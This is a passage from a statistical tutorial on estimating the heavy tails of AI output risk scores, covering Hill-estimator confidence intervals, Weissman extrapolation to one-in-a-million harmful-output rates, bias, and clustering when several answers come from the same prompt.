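The high power values in the Pareto rows are too optimistic for tests that use only the tail. Both studies sampled whole distributions, including the part near the peak, where a lognormal looks least like a Pareto. Scores above a high threshold don't include that part. For 20 scores from the top 2.5% of a lognormal with σ = 1, the rough calculation above gave a power of around 10%, compared with the 51% to 90% in the table.

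Rejection doesn't prove that the tail is light either. One of the alternatives that Ndwandwe and colleagues simulated is a shifted Pareto distribution with tail 4/(x + 3) for x above 1, which is regularly varying with γ = 1. Their tests still rejected the Pareto hypothesis in 32% to 96% of samples of 20, because they test for an exact Pareto distribution rather than a tail that eventually follows a power law.

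*Goodness-of-fit testing for the Pareto type-I distribution* (2026) compares a new test with existing ones and finds that none has the highest power against all the alternatives.

Del Castillo and colleagues took the 2,000 largest daily falls of the dollar against the yen and rejected an exponential tail with a test that combined eight thresholds (p = 0.002). The coefficient of variation for all 2,000 falls was 1.09, well above the 95% point of 1.04 for a sample of that size. At a higher threshold that left roughly the largest 62 falls, the coefficient was 1.14, which is below the 95% point for 50 or 100 observations, so those falls alone would have given no evidence against an exponential tail.

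### How long is the power-law tail?

Even with thousands of observations, different tests can give different starting points for a power law. Malevergne and colleagues conclude that roughly the 1,000 largest US cities follow a power law with an exponent of about 1.4, and that a lognormal fits the smaller ones better. Bee and colleagues analysed the same 25,359 places with three methods. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov rule put 536 cities in the power-law tail, the coefficient-of-variation test put 1,045 to 1,450 there, and a test that starts with a power law and checks whether the data justify extra terms put 1,205 to 1,515 there.

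Bee and colleagues tested the three methods on 25,000 simulated values, of which the top 3,185 followed a Pareto distribution and the rest a lognormal. All three methods put too many values in the Pareto tail on average, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov rule came closest to the true number. For their trade data, Bee and colleagues left out results for fewer than 50 observations because such estimates were likely to be too unstable.

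Bee (2020) proposes fitting a mixture of a lognormal and a Pareto distribution to the whole sample instead of testing the tail alone. This method uses all 2,000 scores but, unlike the Hill estimator, assumes a distribution for the scores outside the tail.

### Log and logit transforms

After a log transform, power-law and lognormal scores both have tails with a limiting shape parameter of zero, so that parameter can't distinguish them when a generalized Pareto distribution is fitted to the log scores. The transform also doesn't remove an upper limit, because if scores can't exceed 1, their logarithms can't exceed 0.

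The logit, log(s/(1 − s)), does remove it. The developer can model the excesses of the logits over a high threshold, extrapolate, and convert the result back to a probability, which always lies between 0 and 1. In the example with mean logit −6, the top 2.5% of logits exceed their threshold by 0.57 on average. An exponential tail with that mean gives a logit of 2.68 at one in a million, or a score of 0.94. This is still higher than the true score of 0.76 because the normal tail is lighter than an exponential one.

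The developer can apply Hill's formula to the odds, s/(1 − s), which are positive, although it doesn't suit the logits. The result is the mean excess of the logits, 0.57 in this example. Because the odds have no upper limit, they could follow a power law, unlike the probability.

The transform also changes what a heavy tail means. On the logit scale, going from 0.99 to 0.999 is about as large a step as going from 0.5 to 0.91. This scale suits a developer who wants to know how extreme the classifier's output can become. It is less useful for someone who wants to know how often a harmful answer occurs. If the scores are well-calibrated probabilities, 0.99 and 0.999 describe almost the same chance of harm, so that person needs the probability scale, where values cannot exceed 1.

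## How wide is a confidence interval from a few dozen observations?

Even if the tail is an exact power law, 25 scores leave γ very uncertain. A 95% confidence interval is calculated by a method whose intervals should contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples, and the share that actually do is called the coverage. With k = 25, the exact interval runs from 0.70 to 1.55 times the Hill estimate. For an estimate of 0.5, that is a range from 0.35 to 0.77, or tail exponents from 1.3 to 2.9, so we can't tell whether the variance is finite.

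### Intervals for an exact power law

The textbook interval treats H as normally distributed and inserts H into the standard error:

H·(1 − 1.96/√k) to H·(1 + 1.96/√k).

When H happens to be low, the estimated standard error is low too, so the interval is short when it needs to be long to reach γ. For Pareto data and k = 25, the interval misses γ in 7% of samples instead of 5%. In nearly all of those samples, γ lies above the upper limit, so the tail is heavier than any value in the interval implies.

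The standard error really depends on the unknown γ. The score interval takes this into account by keeping every γ for which √k·(H/γ − 1) lies between −1.96 and 1.96. Solving for γ gives

H/(1 + 1.96/√k) to H/(1 − 1.96/√k).

It has a finite upper limit only if k is at least 4.

For Pareto data, no normal approximation is necessary. Since kH/γ follows a gamma distribution, 2kH/γ follows a chi-square distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. If q₁ and q₂ are the values with 2.5% of that distribution below and above them, the exact interval is

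2kH/q₂ to 2kH/q₁.

A fourth interval contains every γ whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum, which means 2k·(H/γ − 1 − log(H/γ)) ≤ 3.84. The table gives the limits of all four as multiples of H.

| k | Normal | Score | Likelihood ratio | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.38 to 1.62 | 0.62 to 2.63 | 0.57 to 2.00 | 0.59 to 2.09 |
| 20 | 0.56 to 1.44 | 0.70 to 1.78 | 0.66 to 1.60 | 0.67 to 1.64 |
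| 25 | 0.61 to 1.39 | 0.72 to 1.64 | 0.69 to 1.52 | 0.70 to 1.55 |
| 50 | 0.72 to 1.28 | 0.78 to 1.38 | 0.77 to 1.34 | 0.77 to 1.35 |
| 100 | 0.80 to 1.20 | 0.84 to 1.24 | 0.83 to 1.22 | 0.83 to 1.23 |

For the five log ratios in the worked example, with H = 0.74, the exact interval runs from 0.36 to 2.27. The normal interval runs from 0.09 to 1.38, so its upper end is much too low.

Haeusler and Segers derive formulas for the coverage error of three of these intervals. When the bias is negligible, the coverage of a nominal 95% interval differs from 95% by about −0.50/k for the normal interval, +0.06/k for the score interval and −0.02/k for the likelihood-ratio interval. With k = 10, the normal interval therefore covers about 90%, while the other two are within one percentage point of 95%. The Bartlett correction divides the likelihood-ratio statistic by 1 + 1/(6k), which removes the error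 of order 1/k. At k = 25 this changes the statistic by less than 1%.

One-sided limits are less accurate than two-sided intervals. Cheng and Peng analysed them in 2001 with a shorter expansion and found an error of order 1/√k. The skewness of H raises the coverage of one limit and lowers that of the other, and these errors largely cancel in a two-sided interval. For k = 25, a nominal 95% upper limit from the score method has about 96% coverage, and a lower limit has about 94%. Using the chi-square distribution avoids this error as well.

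### Comparing two models

Suppose a developer tests two models and keeps the top 25 scores of each. If both have γ near 0.5, each Hill estimate has a standard error of 0.10, and their difference has a standard error of 0.14. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% level, the true values must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 of these standard errors apart, or about 0.40, which is roughly the gap between γ = 0.3 and γ = 0.7.

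The ratio of the two estimates gives a more exact test. For Pareto data with equal γ, H₁/H₂ follows an F distribution with 2k and 2k degrees of freedom. With k = 25, the difference is significant if one estimate is more than 1.75 times the other. The test reaches 80% power when the true values differ by a factor of about 2.2.

If the true values are 0.45 and 0.55, the power to detect the difference is only about 11%. Reaching 80% power would take about 390 scores above the threshold for each model, or about 31,000 outputs per model if the threshold stays at the top 1.25%.

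Checking whether the two confidence intervals overlap is a worse test because it misses some significant differences. With k = 25, the exact intervals stop overlapping only when one estimate is 2.2 times the other, but the difference is already significant at a ratio of 1.75.

### What bias does to coverage

All these calculations assume an exact power law. When bias is present, the interval has the wrong centre, and nothing in its width reflects this. By the earlier formula for the ratio of squared bias to variance, the bias at the best k is 0.71 standard errors for ρ = −1 and 1.41 for ρ = −1/4. Shifting a normal distribution by these amounts gives the coverage of a nominal 95% interval:

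| ρ | Bias at the best k, in standard errors | Coverage at the best k | Coverage at half the best k |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.71 | 89% | 94% |
| −1/2 | 1.00 | 83% | 92% |
| −1/4 | 1.41 | 71% | 87% |

A larger sample doesn't improve the coverage, because the k that gives the most accurate estimate grows with n and keeps the bias at the same number of standard errors. Haeusler and Segers call such intervals inconsistent for this reason. That k is too large for 95% coverage. Halving it brings the coverage closer to 95% but makes the interval about 41% wider.

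The table uses only the leading bias term, which understates the bias for slowly converging tails. For 2,000 scores from the Burr distribution with ρ = −1/4, the full bias at k = 27 is 38% of γ, and the exact chi-square interval covers the true value in only about 55% of samples. At k = 100 the interval is much narrower and looks more precise, but it covers the true value in fewer than 1% of samples.

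The direction of the bias also matters. The expansions by Haeusler and Segers give the following approximate coverages for k = 25, ρ = −1 and a bias of half a standard error:

| Interval | Tail looks too heavy | Tail looks too light |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 97% | 83% |
| Score | 91% | 94% |
| Likelihood ratio | 93% | 91% |

The normal interval does well when the bias is positive because the bias raises an upper limit that is otherwise too low. When the bias makes the tail look too light, it lowers that limit further. This makes the interval a poor choice for a developer who is worried about underestimating risk.

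### Empirical likelihood

The methods so far use the fact that the scaled spacings are exponential. In 2002, Lu and Peng proposed using only the fact that the spacings have mean γ. For each candidate γ, their method finds the weights p₁, ..., p_k that maximise the product of the k·p_j, given that the weights add up to 1 and the weighted average of the k spacings equals γ. This maximum is 1 when γ = H, where all the weights are equal, and falls as γ moves away from H. The interval contains every γ for which −2 times the log of the maximum is below 3.84.

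In Lu and Peng's simulations, the empirical-likelihood interval tended to have better coverage than the normal interval. But the method estimates the spread of the spacings from the sample, and with very few spacings that estimate can be badly wrong. The five scaled spacings in the worked example happen to lie close together, between 0.59 and 0.93, which is rare for exponential variables. The empirical-likelihood interval contains only weighted averages of these spacings, so it is narrower than 0.34, while the exact interval has a width of 1.9.

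Empirical likelihood also inherits the bias of the Hill estimator. *Bias-corrected empirical likelihood-based inference for the tail index under heavy-tailed models* adds the trend from the exponential regression model. It fixes ρ at a conventional value, usually −1, and estimates γ and the trend's coefficient b. The interval contains every γ that fits the data well enough when combined with the best-fitting b for that γ.

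The simulations used 1,000 samples of 500 values from Student t and Burr distributions. The ordinary Hill and empirical-likelihood intervals covered the true value much less often than 95% when ρ was close to zero or k was moderately large. The corrected interval with ρ fixed at −1 mostly kept its coverage near 95% at moderate k when the true ρ was between −1 and −0.5, but it began to fail when the true ρ was closer to zero. For the Burr distribution with ρ = −1/3, only the corrected interval with ρ fixed at −0.5 kept its coverage near 95%.

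Fitting the trend also reduces precision. At k = 25 the standard error is 40% of γ with ρ fixed at −1 and 60% with ρ fixed at −0.5, and the interval can include negative values. The argument for the correction depends on the simulations, because the method's theorems assume that the bias shrinks faster than 1/√k, and under that condition the ordinary Hill interval is also valid in large samples and is half as wide.

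### Allowing for the worst bias

Sasaki and Wang (2022), in *On Uniform Confidence Intervals for the Tail Index and the Extreme Quantile*, prove that no method can produce short intervals that are always reliable. They consider all tails whose departure from a Pareto distribution stays below a given bound. An interval that keeps its coverage for every tail in this family must have an average length of at least a constant times the worst bias in the family.

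Their alternative is to widen the interval by that bias:

H ± ( 1.96·H/√k + largest bias allowed for ).

The user has to supply the largest bias, since estimating it from the data requires further assumptions. A rule of thumb is to allow for 10% of γ, which makes the assumption about bias explicit but doesn't justify it. At k = 25, this allowance widens the interval to between 0.51 and 1.49 times H. An allowance of 10% would still be too small for the Burr example, where the bias is 38%.

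Sasaki and Wang also calculate how much wider the intervals must be if the analyst looks at a range of k. The multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.54 when the smallest k is half the largest, and to 2.85 when it is a tenth. A developer who inspects every k from 25 to 50 should therefore use ±51% instead of ±39% at k = 25, before adding anything for bias.

### Treating k as a constant

The fixed-k approach that Müller and Wang introduced in 2017 holds k constant while n grows. With k = 25, the intervals are meant to be valid for exactly 25 observations.

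Müller and Watson (2024), in *Time Varying Extremes*, explain the limit law behind it. For large n, the k largest observations jointly behave like

X(i) ≈ b + a·( (E₁ + ... + E_i)^(−ξ) − 1 )/ξ, for i = 1 to k,

where the E's are independent exponential variables with mean 1, a and b are an unknown scale and location, and ξ is the shape of the tail. The formula also covers ξ = 0, with the logarithm as its limit. The values depend on each other because E₁ appears in all of them, E₂ in all but the first, and so on.

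Wang and Xiao (2020), in *Estimation and Inference about Tail Features with Tail Censored Data*, turn this law into an interval for ξ. Without censoring, the steps are:

1. Replace each score by (X(i) − X(k))/(X(1) − X(k)), which removes a and b. The six scores 40, 22, 15, 11, 9 and 8 become 1, 0.44, 0.22, 0.09, 0.03 and 0.
2. Calculate the density of these values for a candidate ξ, and compare it with the average density over all the values of ξ considered possible.
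3. Reject the candidate if the average is too many times larger. Simulation from the limit law gives the cutoff.
4. Repeat for other candidates. The interval consists of those that the test doesn't reject.

The method needs independent scores and a generalized Pareto tail over slightly more than the top k/n of the distribution, or just over 1.25% for 25 scores out of 2,000. It doesn't need a second-order condition. The user also has to set a range for ξ. Müller and Wang used −0.5 to 0.5, and Wang and Xiao used 0 to 1 in their simulations.

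Wang and Xiao tested these intervals on four distributions with γ = 0.5, using the top 5% of each sample but hiding the largest 0.1% of values. The table compares the average lengths of their intervals with those of the exact chi-square interval for Pareto data with the same k and no values hidden.

| n | k | Coverage of fixed-k interval | Length of fixed-k interval | Length of exact Hill interval |
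|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 94% to 95% | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 93% to 94% | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| 5,000 | 250 | 92% to 94% | 0.38 to 0.39 | 0.12 |

The fixed-k intervals are two to three times as long, mainly because the method also estimates an unknown location. They would be even longer if values were not restricted to between 0 and 1. Within that range, an interval of length 0.70 excludes less than a third of the possible values. At k = 25, where a generalized Pareto fit has a standard error of 0.30, an interval of this kind would exclude very little of the range.

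The chi-square interval for H is also a fixed-k interval, because it is valid for large n with k held constant, assuming only regular variation. Müller and Watson don't use it because it fixes the location b, and for any sample size there are generalized Pareto tails whose location makes the interval badly wrong. The developer has to decide whether the zero of the score scale is meaningful. If it isn't, the longer interval describes the uncertainty better.

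Fixed-k inference doesn't provide a way to choose k. Müller and Watson report a result by Müller and Wang that rules out choosing k automatically. If a rule lets k grow as it should for Pareto data, inference with that rule is arbitrarily misleading for some other distributions, even though any constant k would have been valid. They recommend choosing k from prior knowledge or showing the results for several values.

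Pooling several samples can make the intervals more informative. Müller and Watson combined data on the 30 largest US cities in each of four years between 1900 and 2020 and concluded that the tail index was below 1, the value implied by Zipf's law. They used 120 values in total and treated the four years as independent samples.

In simulations with 2,000 observations, Wang and Xiao also hid the largest 1% and calculated ordinary Hill intervals from the rest as if nothing were missing. For three of the four distributions, the nominal 95% intervals almost never contained the true γ, and for the fourth they did so in 12% of samples. The estimates were too low by 0.12 to 0.18. A pipeline that discards its worst outputs, for example because a filter blocks them before scoring, would make the tail look too light in the same way.

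### Erring on the safe side

A two-sided interval treats both kinds of error alike, although overestimating α is usually the costlier mistake. The ordinary estimate 1/H makes this mistake slightly more than half the time, in 53% of Pareto samples with k = 25. Gösgens and colleagues reduce this chance by using

(1 − θ)/H, with θ between 0 and 1.

This exceeds α exactly when H falls below (1 − θ)γ. For Pareto data, the chance of that is at most

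e^(−k·f(θ)), with f(θ) = −θ − log(1 − θ) as before.

The rate function f is about θ²/2 for small θ and grows faster than that for larger θ. For θ = 0.3 it equals 0.057, so every 12 extra scores halve the bound. The bound is loose. With θ = 0.3 and k = 25 it is 24%, but the gamma distribution gives a chance of only 5%, so the next table uses the gamma distribution.

| θ | Estimate of α when H = 0.5 | Chance of overestimating α, k = 25 | Chance of overestimating α, k = 50 |
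|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 53% | 52% |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 16% | 7% |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 5% | 1% |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 1% | 0.05% |

The drawback is a known bias. As the sample grows, the estimate approaches (1 − θ)α instead of α. With θ = 0.3 and a true exponent of 2.5, it approaches 1.75, so even a developer who collects a very large number of outputs would wrongly conclude that the variance is infinite.

For a single sample, the rescaled estimate is a one-sided confidence limit. With k = 25, the exact 95% lower limit for α is 0.695/H, which corresponds to θ = 0.305. As k grows, a confidence limit keeps the chance of error at 5% while θ shrinks, whereas Gösgens and colleagues keep θ constant while the chance of error shrinks exponentially. Reducing the chance of error to one in a thousand with θ = 0.3 takes about 86 scores for Pareto data, or 122 if the developer relies on the bound.

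The optimality result by Gösgens and colleagues covers only estimators that don't depend on the unit of measurement. Outside that group, a multiple of log(n/k)/log X(k) does better in theory. But this estimate changes when the scores are multiplied by 100, so few people would want to use it.

The exponential rate also requires n/k to be large enough for the power law to be accurate. With 25 scores, a 10% downward bias in the Hill estimate raises the chance of overestimating α with θ = 0.3 from 5% to about 13%.

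## How far can the tail be extrapolated beyond the data?

In 1978, Ishay Weissman published a method for using the k largest observations to estimate levels that scores rarely exceed, such as the one-in-a-million score. With the Hill estimate, H, the calculation takes one line, but any error in H has a larger effect the further the estimated level lies beyond the data.

### The Weissman formulas

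About k/n of all scores lie above the threshold X(k+1). Under a power law, a share (x/X(k+1))^(−α) of those also exceed a higher level x. Multiplying the two shares and replacing α with 1/H gives the estimated tail probability:

P(X > x) ≈ (k/n)·( x/X(k+1) )^(−1/H).

Setting this equal to p and solving for x gives the estimated quantile, the formula used earlier to find the best k for a distant target:

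X(k+1)·( k/(np) )^H.

Allouche, El Methni and Girard (2022), in *A refined Weissman estimator for extreme quantiles*, call d = k/(np) the extrapolation factor. A score above the target is d times rarer than a score above the threshold.

Suppose the six largest of 2,000 scores are 40, 22, 15, 11, 9 and 8. With k = 5, the threshold is 8 and H is 0.74. The estimated probability of a score above 100 is then 0.0025 × 12.5^(−1.36), or about one in 12,000. For a probability of one in a million, d is 2,500 and the estimated score is about 2,560, which is 64 times the largest score in the test.

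### How an error in H grows

The logarithm of the estimated quantile is

log X(k+1) + H·log d,

so an error in H is multiplied by log d. Since H has a standard error of γ/√k, the log quantile has a standard error of about

(γ/√k)·log d.

The threshold is random too, but this adds less than 1% to the standard error when d is 12,500.

For the probability of exceeding a fixed level x, the error comes through 1/H. A small relative error in H causes an equal and opposite relative error in 1/H. The exponent multiplies log(x/X(k+1)), which is γ·log d at the true quantile, so γ cancels and the log probability has a standard error of about

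log d/√k.

A heavier tail makes H noisier, but it also makes the probability less sensitive to the exponent.

With n = 2,000, k = 25 and p equal to one in a million, d is 12,500 and log d is 9.43. If γ = 0.5, the standard error is 0.94 for the log quantile and 1.89 for the log probability. Multiplying by 1.96 and exponentiating gives 95% ranges that extend in each direction by a factor of about 6 for the quantile and about 40 for the probability. The table shows how these ranges depend on the target.

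| Target | d | Quantile, in multiples of the threshold | 95% factor for the quantile | 95% factor for the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in 2,000 | 25 | 5 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| One in 20,000 | 250 | 16 | 3.0 | 8.7 |
| One in a million | 12,500 | 112 | 6.4 | 40 |
| One in a billion | 12,500,000 | 3,540 | 25 | 600 |

These ranges are based on a normal approximation to the distribution of H. When H = 0.5, the exact interval for γ is 0.35 to 0.77, which extends further above H than below it, and extrapolation increases this asymmetry. The exact interval gives a one-in-a-million score between 27 and about 1,460 times the threshold, compared with 18 to 710 times under the normal approximation.

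More data would narrow the ranges if the power law were exact. If the developer kept the top 1.25% of scores, they would need about 14,000 outputs to estimate the one-in-a-million score to within a factor of 2 in either direction. They would need about 57,000 outputs to estimate the probability with the same precision.

### Adding bias

The power law is rarely exact, and the error this causes can be large. For the Burr distribution with ρ = −1/4, the leading bias formula put the Hill estimate for 2,000 scores about 27% too high at the best k. If γ = 0.5, this error adds 0.135 to the exponent of d. With d = 12,500, that alone multiplies the estimated one-in-a-million quantile by 12,500^0.135, or about 3.6.

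The net error differs somewhat because the true quantile also departs from a pure power law. At k = 25, this distribution's one-in-a-million score is 237 times the threshold, whereas a power law with the right γ would put it at 112 times. The full bias of H at that k is about 37%, and extrapolating with the average H puts the score at 647 times the threshold. The estimated quantile is therefore 2.7 times too high, and the estimated probability of exceeding the true one-in-a-million score is 4.3 times too high.

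A negative bias can do more harm. For the Pareto distribution with γ = 0.5 and 5 added to every score, the average Hill estimate at k = 50 was 0.33. With that estimate, the formula gives a one-in-a-million score of about 330 instead of 1,005, and it underestimates the probability of a score above 1,005 by a factor of 28.

### Why the two directions of error differ in cost

Overestimating α is the more dangerous mistake because a developer who thinks catastrophic scores are rarer than they are may release a model with weak safeguards. Underestimating α only leads to unnecessary precautions. Gösgens and colleagues point out that the factor by which the estimated probability is wrong grows without limit as the level rises. If the true α is 2 and the estimate is 2.4, the estimated probability is about 6 times too low at 100 times the threshold and 16 times too low at 1,000 times the threshold.

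With few scores, large errors are also more likely to be underestimates of the risk, which are the dangerous kind. For Pareto data and k = 25, the estimated probability of exceeding the true one-in-a-million score is more than ten times too low in about 16% of samples and more than ten times too high in about 6%.

For H = 0.5 and k = 25, the estimate of α is 1/H = 2, and its one-sided 95% lower limit is 1.39. Using this limit in place of 1/H raises the estimated one-in-a-million score from 112 to about 890 times the threshold.

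### Different k for the threshold and the slope

The ordinary Weissman estimator uses the same k for the threshold and for H. Allouche and colleagues instead use k for the threshold and a smaller number, k′, for the Hill estimate. They choose k′ so that two biases cancel. One is the bias of H(k′) multiplied by log d, and the other is the true quantile's departure from a power law that starts at the threshold. In the Hall–Welsh class, this gives

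k′ = k·( (−ρ/(1 − ρ))·log d/(1 − d^ρ) )^(1/ρ).

They call the result the refined Weissman estimator. Its standard error on the log scale is about γ·log d/√k′, so using a smaller k′ to reduce the bias increases the noise. For n = 2,000, k = 100 and a one-in-a-million target, the formula gives k′ = 18 when ρ = −1 and only 3 when ρ = −1/4. With γ = 0.5, going from 100 to 18 values widens the 95% margin of error for the quantile from a factor of 2.9 to a factor of 12.

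The method is therefore hard to use with a few dozen scores. At k = 25, k′ would be 5 for ρ = −1 and 1 for ρ = −1/4. The developer also has to estimate ρ, and the version that Allouche and colleagues tested would use 1,985 of the 2,000 scores for that estimate.

### Correcting the bias directly

Another approach replaces H in the Weissman formula with the corrected Hill estimator. This can make the quantile estimate worse, because the bias of H partly offsets the true tail's departure from a power law. In the Burr example with k = 25, the ordinary formula, evaluated at average values, gives 2.7 times the true one-in-a-million score. Correcting H with the true ρ and β lowers this to 0.48 times the true score, a dangerous underestimate.

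Gomes and Pestana proposed in 2007 to correct the extrapolation factor as well. Their corrected Weissman estimator multiplies d by

exp( β̂·(n/k)^ρ̂·(d^ρ̂ − 1)/ρ̂ )

before raising it to the power of the corrected Hill estimate. In the Burr example, again with the true ρ and β, the result is 0.89 times the true score. In practice, errors in ρ̂ and β̂ would add to this.

For tail probabilities, Beirlant and colleagues replace the fitted power law with a distribution that has an extra term for the departure from it.

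### How well do the corrections work?

Allouche and colleagues compared eight quantile estimators on 1,000 samples of 500 values from each of 48 distributions. They estimated the levels that are exceeded once in 500 and once in 1,000 draws, and chose k with an automatic search for a stable range of estimates. The table gives some of the root mean squared errors, as percentages of the true quantile. NHW is a distribution they constructed for the test, and it lies outside the Hall–Welsh class.

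| Distribution | Target | Weissman | Refined Weissman | Corrected Weissman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burr, γ = 0.5, ρ = −1 | One in 500 | 92% | 32% | 31% |
| Burr, γ = 0.5, ρ = −1 | One in 1,000 | over 100% | 38% | 37% |
| Burr, γ = 0.25, ρ = −1/4 | One in 500 | over 100% | 30% | over 100% |
| Fréchet, γ = 0.5 | One in 500 | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| NHW, γ = 0.25, ρ = −1 | One in 500 | 8% | 17% | 17% |

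At least one of the eight estimators had an error below 100% in 94 of the 96 combinations of distribution and target. The refined estimator was the most accurate in 30 of these 94, the corrected Weissman estimator in 24 and the ordinary Weissman estimator in 8. All eight estimators had errors above 100% for the Burr distribution with γ = 0.5 and ρ = −1/8.

The ordinary estimator's poor results may be partly due to the search for k, since a Hill plot can be stable where the estimate is badly biased. The targets are also close to the edge of the data. The rarest is only twice as rare as one in n, whereas a one-in-a-million target with 2,000 scores is 500 times as rare as one in n.

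The estimators can disagree even at the edge of the data. In the same paper, Allouche and colleagues use 371 Belgian car insurance claims of at least €1.2 million to estimate the one-in-371 claim. The ordinary formula gives €11.8 million, the refined and corrected versions give €8.3 million and €8.2 million, and five others give about €7.1 million. They prefer the refined and corrected estimates, partly because the largest observed claim was €7.9 million. That is weak evidence, because a sample's maximum varies a lot. With γ near 0.28, the logarithm of the maximum has a standard deviation of about 0.36.

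Danielsson and de Vries tested slightly more distant targets, using 250 samples of 5,000 values and a relative of the Hill estimator. For a Student t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, the estimated one-in-15,000 level averaged 16.0, close to the true 14.5. For the stable distribution with α = 1.8, the estimate averaged 32.7, but the true level was 56.0. The spread between samples was only 26% of that average, so most samples would have given a similar underestimate.

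They also checked predictions against real losses. For 500 random portfolios of seven US stocks, they used windows of 1,500 days to predict the loss that a portfolio should exceed on one day in 20,000. Over 1,000 later days, each portfolio exceeded it 0.06 times on average, compared with an expected 0.05. The match is close, but all the portfolios contained the same stocks on the same days, so the average depends on very few separate market events.

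### How small can p be?

Theory sets only a loose limit on p. *The coupling method in extreme value theory* shows that, when ρ is below zero and the bias is negligible, the estimated quantile converges to the true one only if log d/√k goes to zero. *Risk measure estimation for β-mixing time series and applications* (2017) calls essentially the same condition usual for extreme quantiles. If k grows like a power of n, the condition allows p to shrink like any fixed power of 1/n, even n^(−100), because log d then grows only like log n.

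The condition is more informative when applied to a single sample. If the developer accepts a standard error of 0.5 on the log scale, the 95% range is a factor of 2.7 each way. With n = 2,000, k = 25 and γ = 0.5, log d can then be at most 5 when estimating a quantile, which allows targets down to about one in 12,000. When estimating a probability, log d can be at most 2.5, which allows targets down to only about one in 1,000, and the sample already contains about two scores that rare.

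Bias separately limits how far the tail can be extrapolated. In *Large deviations of tail estimators based on the Pareto approximation* (1987), Smith and Weissman derive conditions under which the relative error of the tail probability vanishes as the threshold and the distance beyond it grow together. They present the results as a warning against automatic extrapolation. In *On the estimation of extreme tail probabilities* (1997), Hall and Weissman note that estimating such probabilities well requires quantifying the accuracy of the power-law approximation, and they propose a bootstrap method for doing so.

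de Valk (2013), in *Approximation of high quantiles from intermediate quantiles*, studies probabilities far below 1/n, of the form n^(−τ) with τ above 1. For n = 2,000, one in a million corresponds to τ = 1.8. Regular variation alone guarantees only a weak kind of accuracy there. The error in the log quantile becomes small relative to the log distance from the threshold, but the quantile itself can still be wrong by a growing factor. For example, a 10% error in the log distance is a factor of 1.6 at one in a million and 2.3 at one in a billion, with γ = 0.5 and k = 25. For a lognormal tail, a generalized Pareto extrapolation fails even this weak criterion.

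As an alternative, de Valk lets the slope of the log quantile change with distance. Write y for log(n/k) and z for log(1/p). The estimated quantile is then the threshold multiplied by

exp( g·( (z/y)^θ − 1 )/θ ),

where g sets the slope at the threshold and θ sets how it changes. With θ = 1 this is the Weissman formula, while a lognormal tail has θ = 1/2. The formula covers more kinds of tail, but the developer has to estimate θ as well.

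### The assumption that the power law continues

The Weissman formulas assume that the power law fitted just above the threshold continues unchanged to the target. No test can check this beyond the observed range, because regions without data contain no information, as Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) point out in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*.

In De Valk's formula, the extrapolated score depends heavily on θ. For a tail with a local slope of 0.5 at the top 1.25% of scores, the one-in-a-million score is 30 times the threshold if θ = 1/2, 112 times if θ = 1 and about 830 times if θ = 3/2. These tails also differ within the sample, but the differences are hard to detect with 25 scores above the threshold.

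An abrupt change beyond the data, like the one Gösgens and colleagues construct, can cause an even larger error. Suppose γ is 0.5 up to the one-in-20,000 score and 1 beyond it. About 90% of samples of 2,000 contain no score from the heavier part. Even if the developer knew the first part exactly, the extrapolated one-in-a-million score would be about 7 times too low. If the score has a ceiling, the extrapolated score is too high instead.

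The distribution can also change after the test. *Tail Risk Analysis for Financial Time Series* (2024) estimates the 99% quantile of daily losses on the S&P 500 share index from data for 2000 to 2007. In a year of about 250 trading days, two or three losses should exceed that estimate, but 27 did in 2008. Losses exceeded the ordinary sample quantile, which involves no extrapolation, 26 times. Better tail estimation would not have solved this problem, and it would not help a developer whose users send different queries from those in the test.

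## What changes when the scores are not independent?

Most of the standard errors so far assume the scores are independent. A developer who samples several answers to each prompt breaks this assumption, because some prompts produce bad answers far more often than others. If the 2,000 outputs are ten answers to each of 200 prompts, the 50 worst scores could come from only five prompts.

### Fifty scores from five prompts

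In the extreme case, all ten answers to a prompt get the same score. The top 50 scores are then five different values, each repeated ten times, and H(50) equals the Hill estimate from those five values alone. In general, if every extreme score appears r times, the top k scores contain only k/r different values. For Pareto data, the variance of H is then

γ²/(k/r) = r·γ²/k.

With k = 50 and r = 10, the standard error is 45% of γ instead of 14%. The exact 95% interval runs from 0.49 to 3.08 times H, whereas the formula for 50 independent scores gives 0.77 to 1.35.

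Prompts rarely contribute equally to the top k scores. If prompt j contributes n_j identical scores, the top k give about as much information as k²/Σn_j² independent scores. For example, if five prompts contribute 30, 10, 5, 3 and 2 of the top 50 scores, those 50 give only about as much information as 2.4 independent scores.

Answers to the same prompt usually differ, which makes the loss smaller. If each prompt supplies r of the top scores, and the log ratios of two answers to the same prompt have correlation c, the variance of the Hill estimate is multiplied by 1 + (r − 1)c. For r = 10 and c = 0.3 this factor is 3.7, so 50 scores give about the same precision as 14 independent ones.

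Whether the groups persist further into the tail depends on their cause. Suppose each score is a prompt factor multiplied by an independent factor for the individual answer. If the prompt factor has the heavier tail, even the most extreme scores come in groups, but if the answer factor does, the groups break up as the threshold rises. A developer can look for this breakup by counting the distinct prompts that produced the top 50, 20 and 10 scores.

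### The extremal index

This grouping is called clustering of extremes, and the extremal index θ measures it. If the scores are independent and an average of τ of the n scores exceed a high level, the chance that none exceeds it is about e^(−τ). For many dependent sequences, the chance is about e^(−θτ), with θ between 0 and 1. *Tail Risk Analysis for Financial Time Series* gives the simplest example, in which each value in an independent series is repeated r times and θ equals 1/r. More generally, 1/θ is usually the average number of extreme values in a cluster.

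*Extreme quantile estimation for dependent data, with applications to finance* (Drees, 2003) also interprets θ as a loss of sample size, because the maximum of n dependent values behaves like the maximum of nθ independent ones. This matters for a test that finds no failures. Finding none in 2,000 independent outputs rules out failure rates above about 0.15% at the 95% level. If failures come in clusters of ten, the same result rules out only rates above about 1.5%.

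### The variance under dependence

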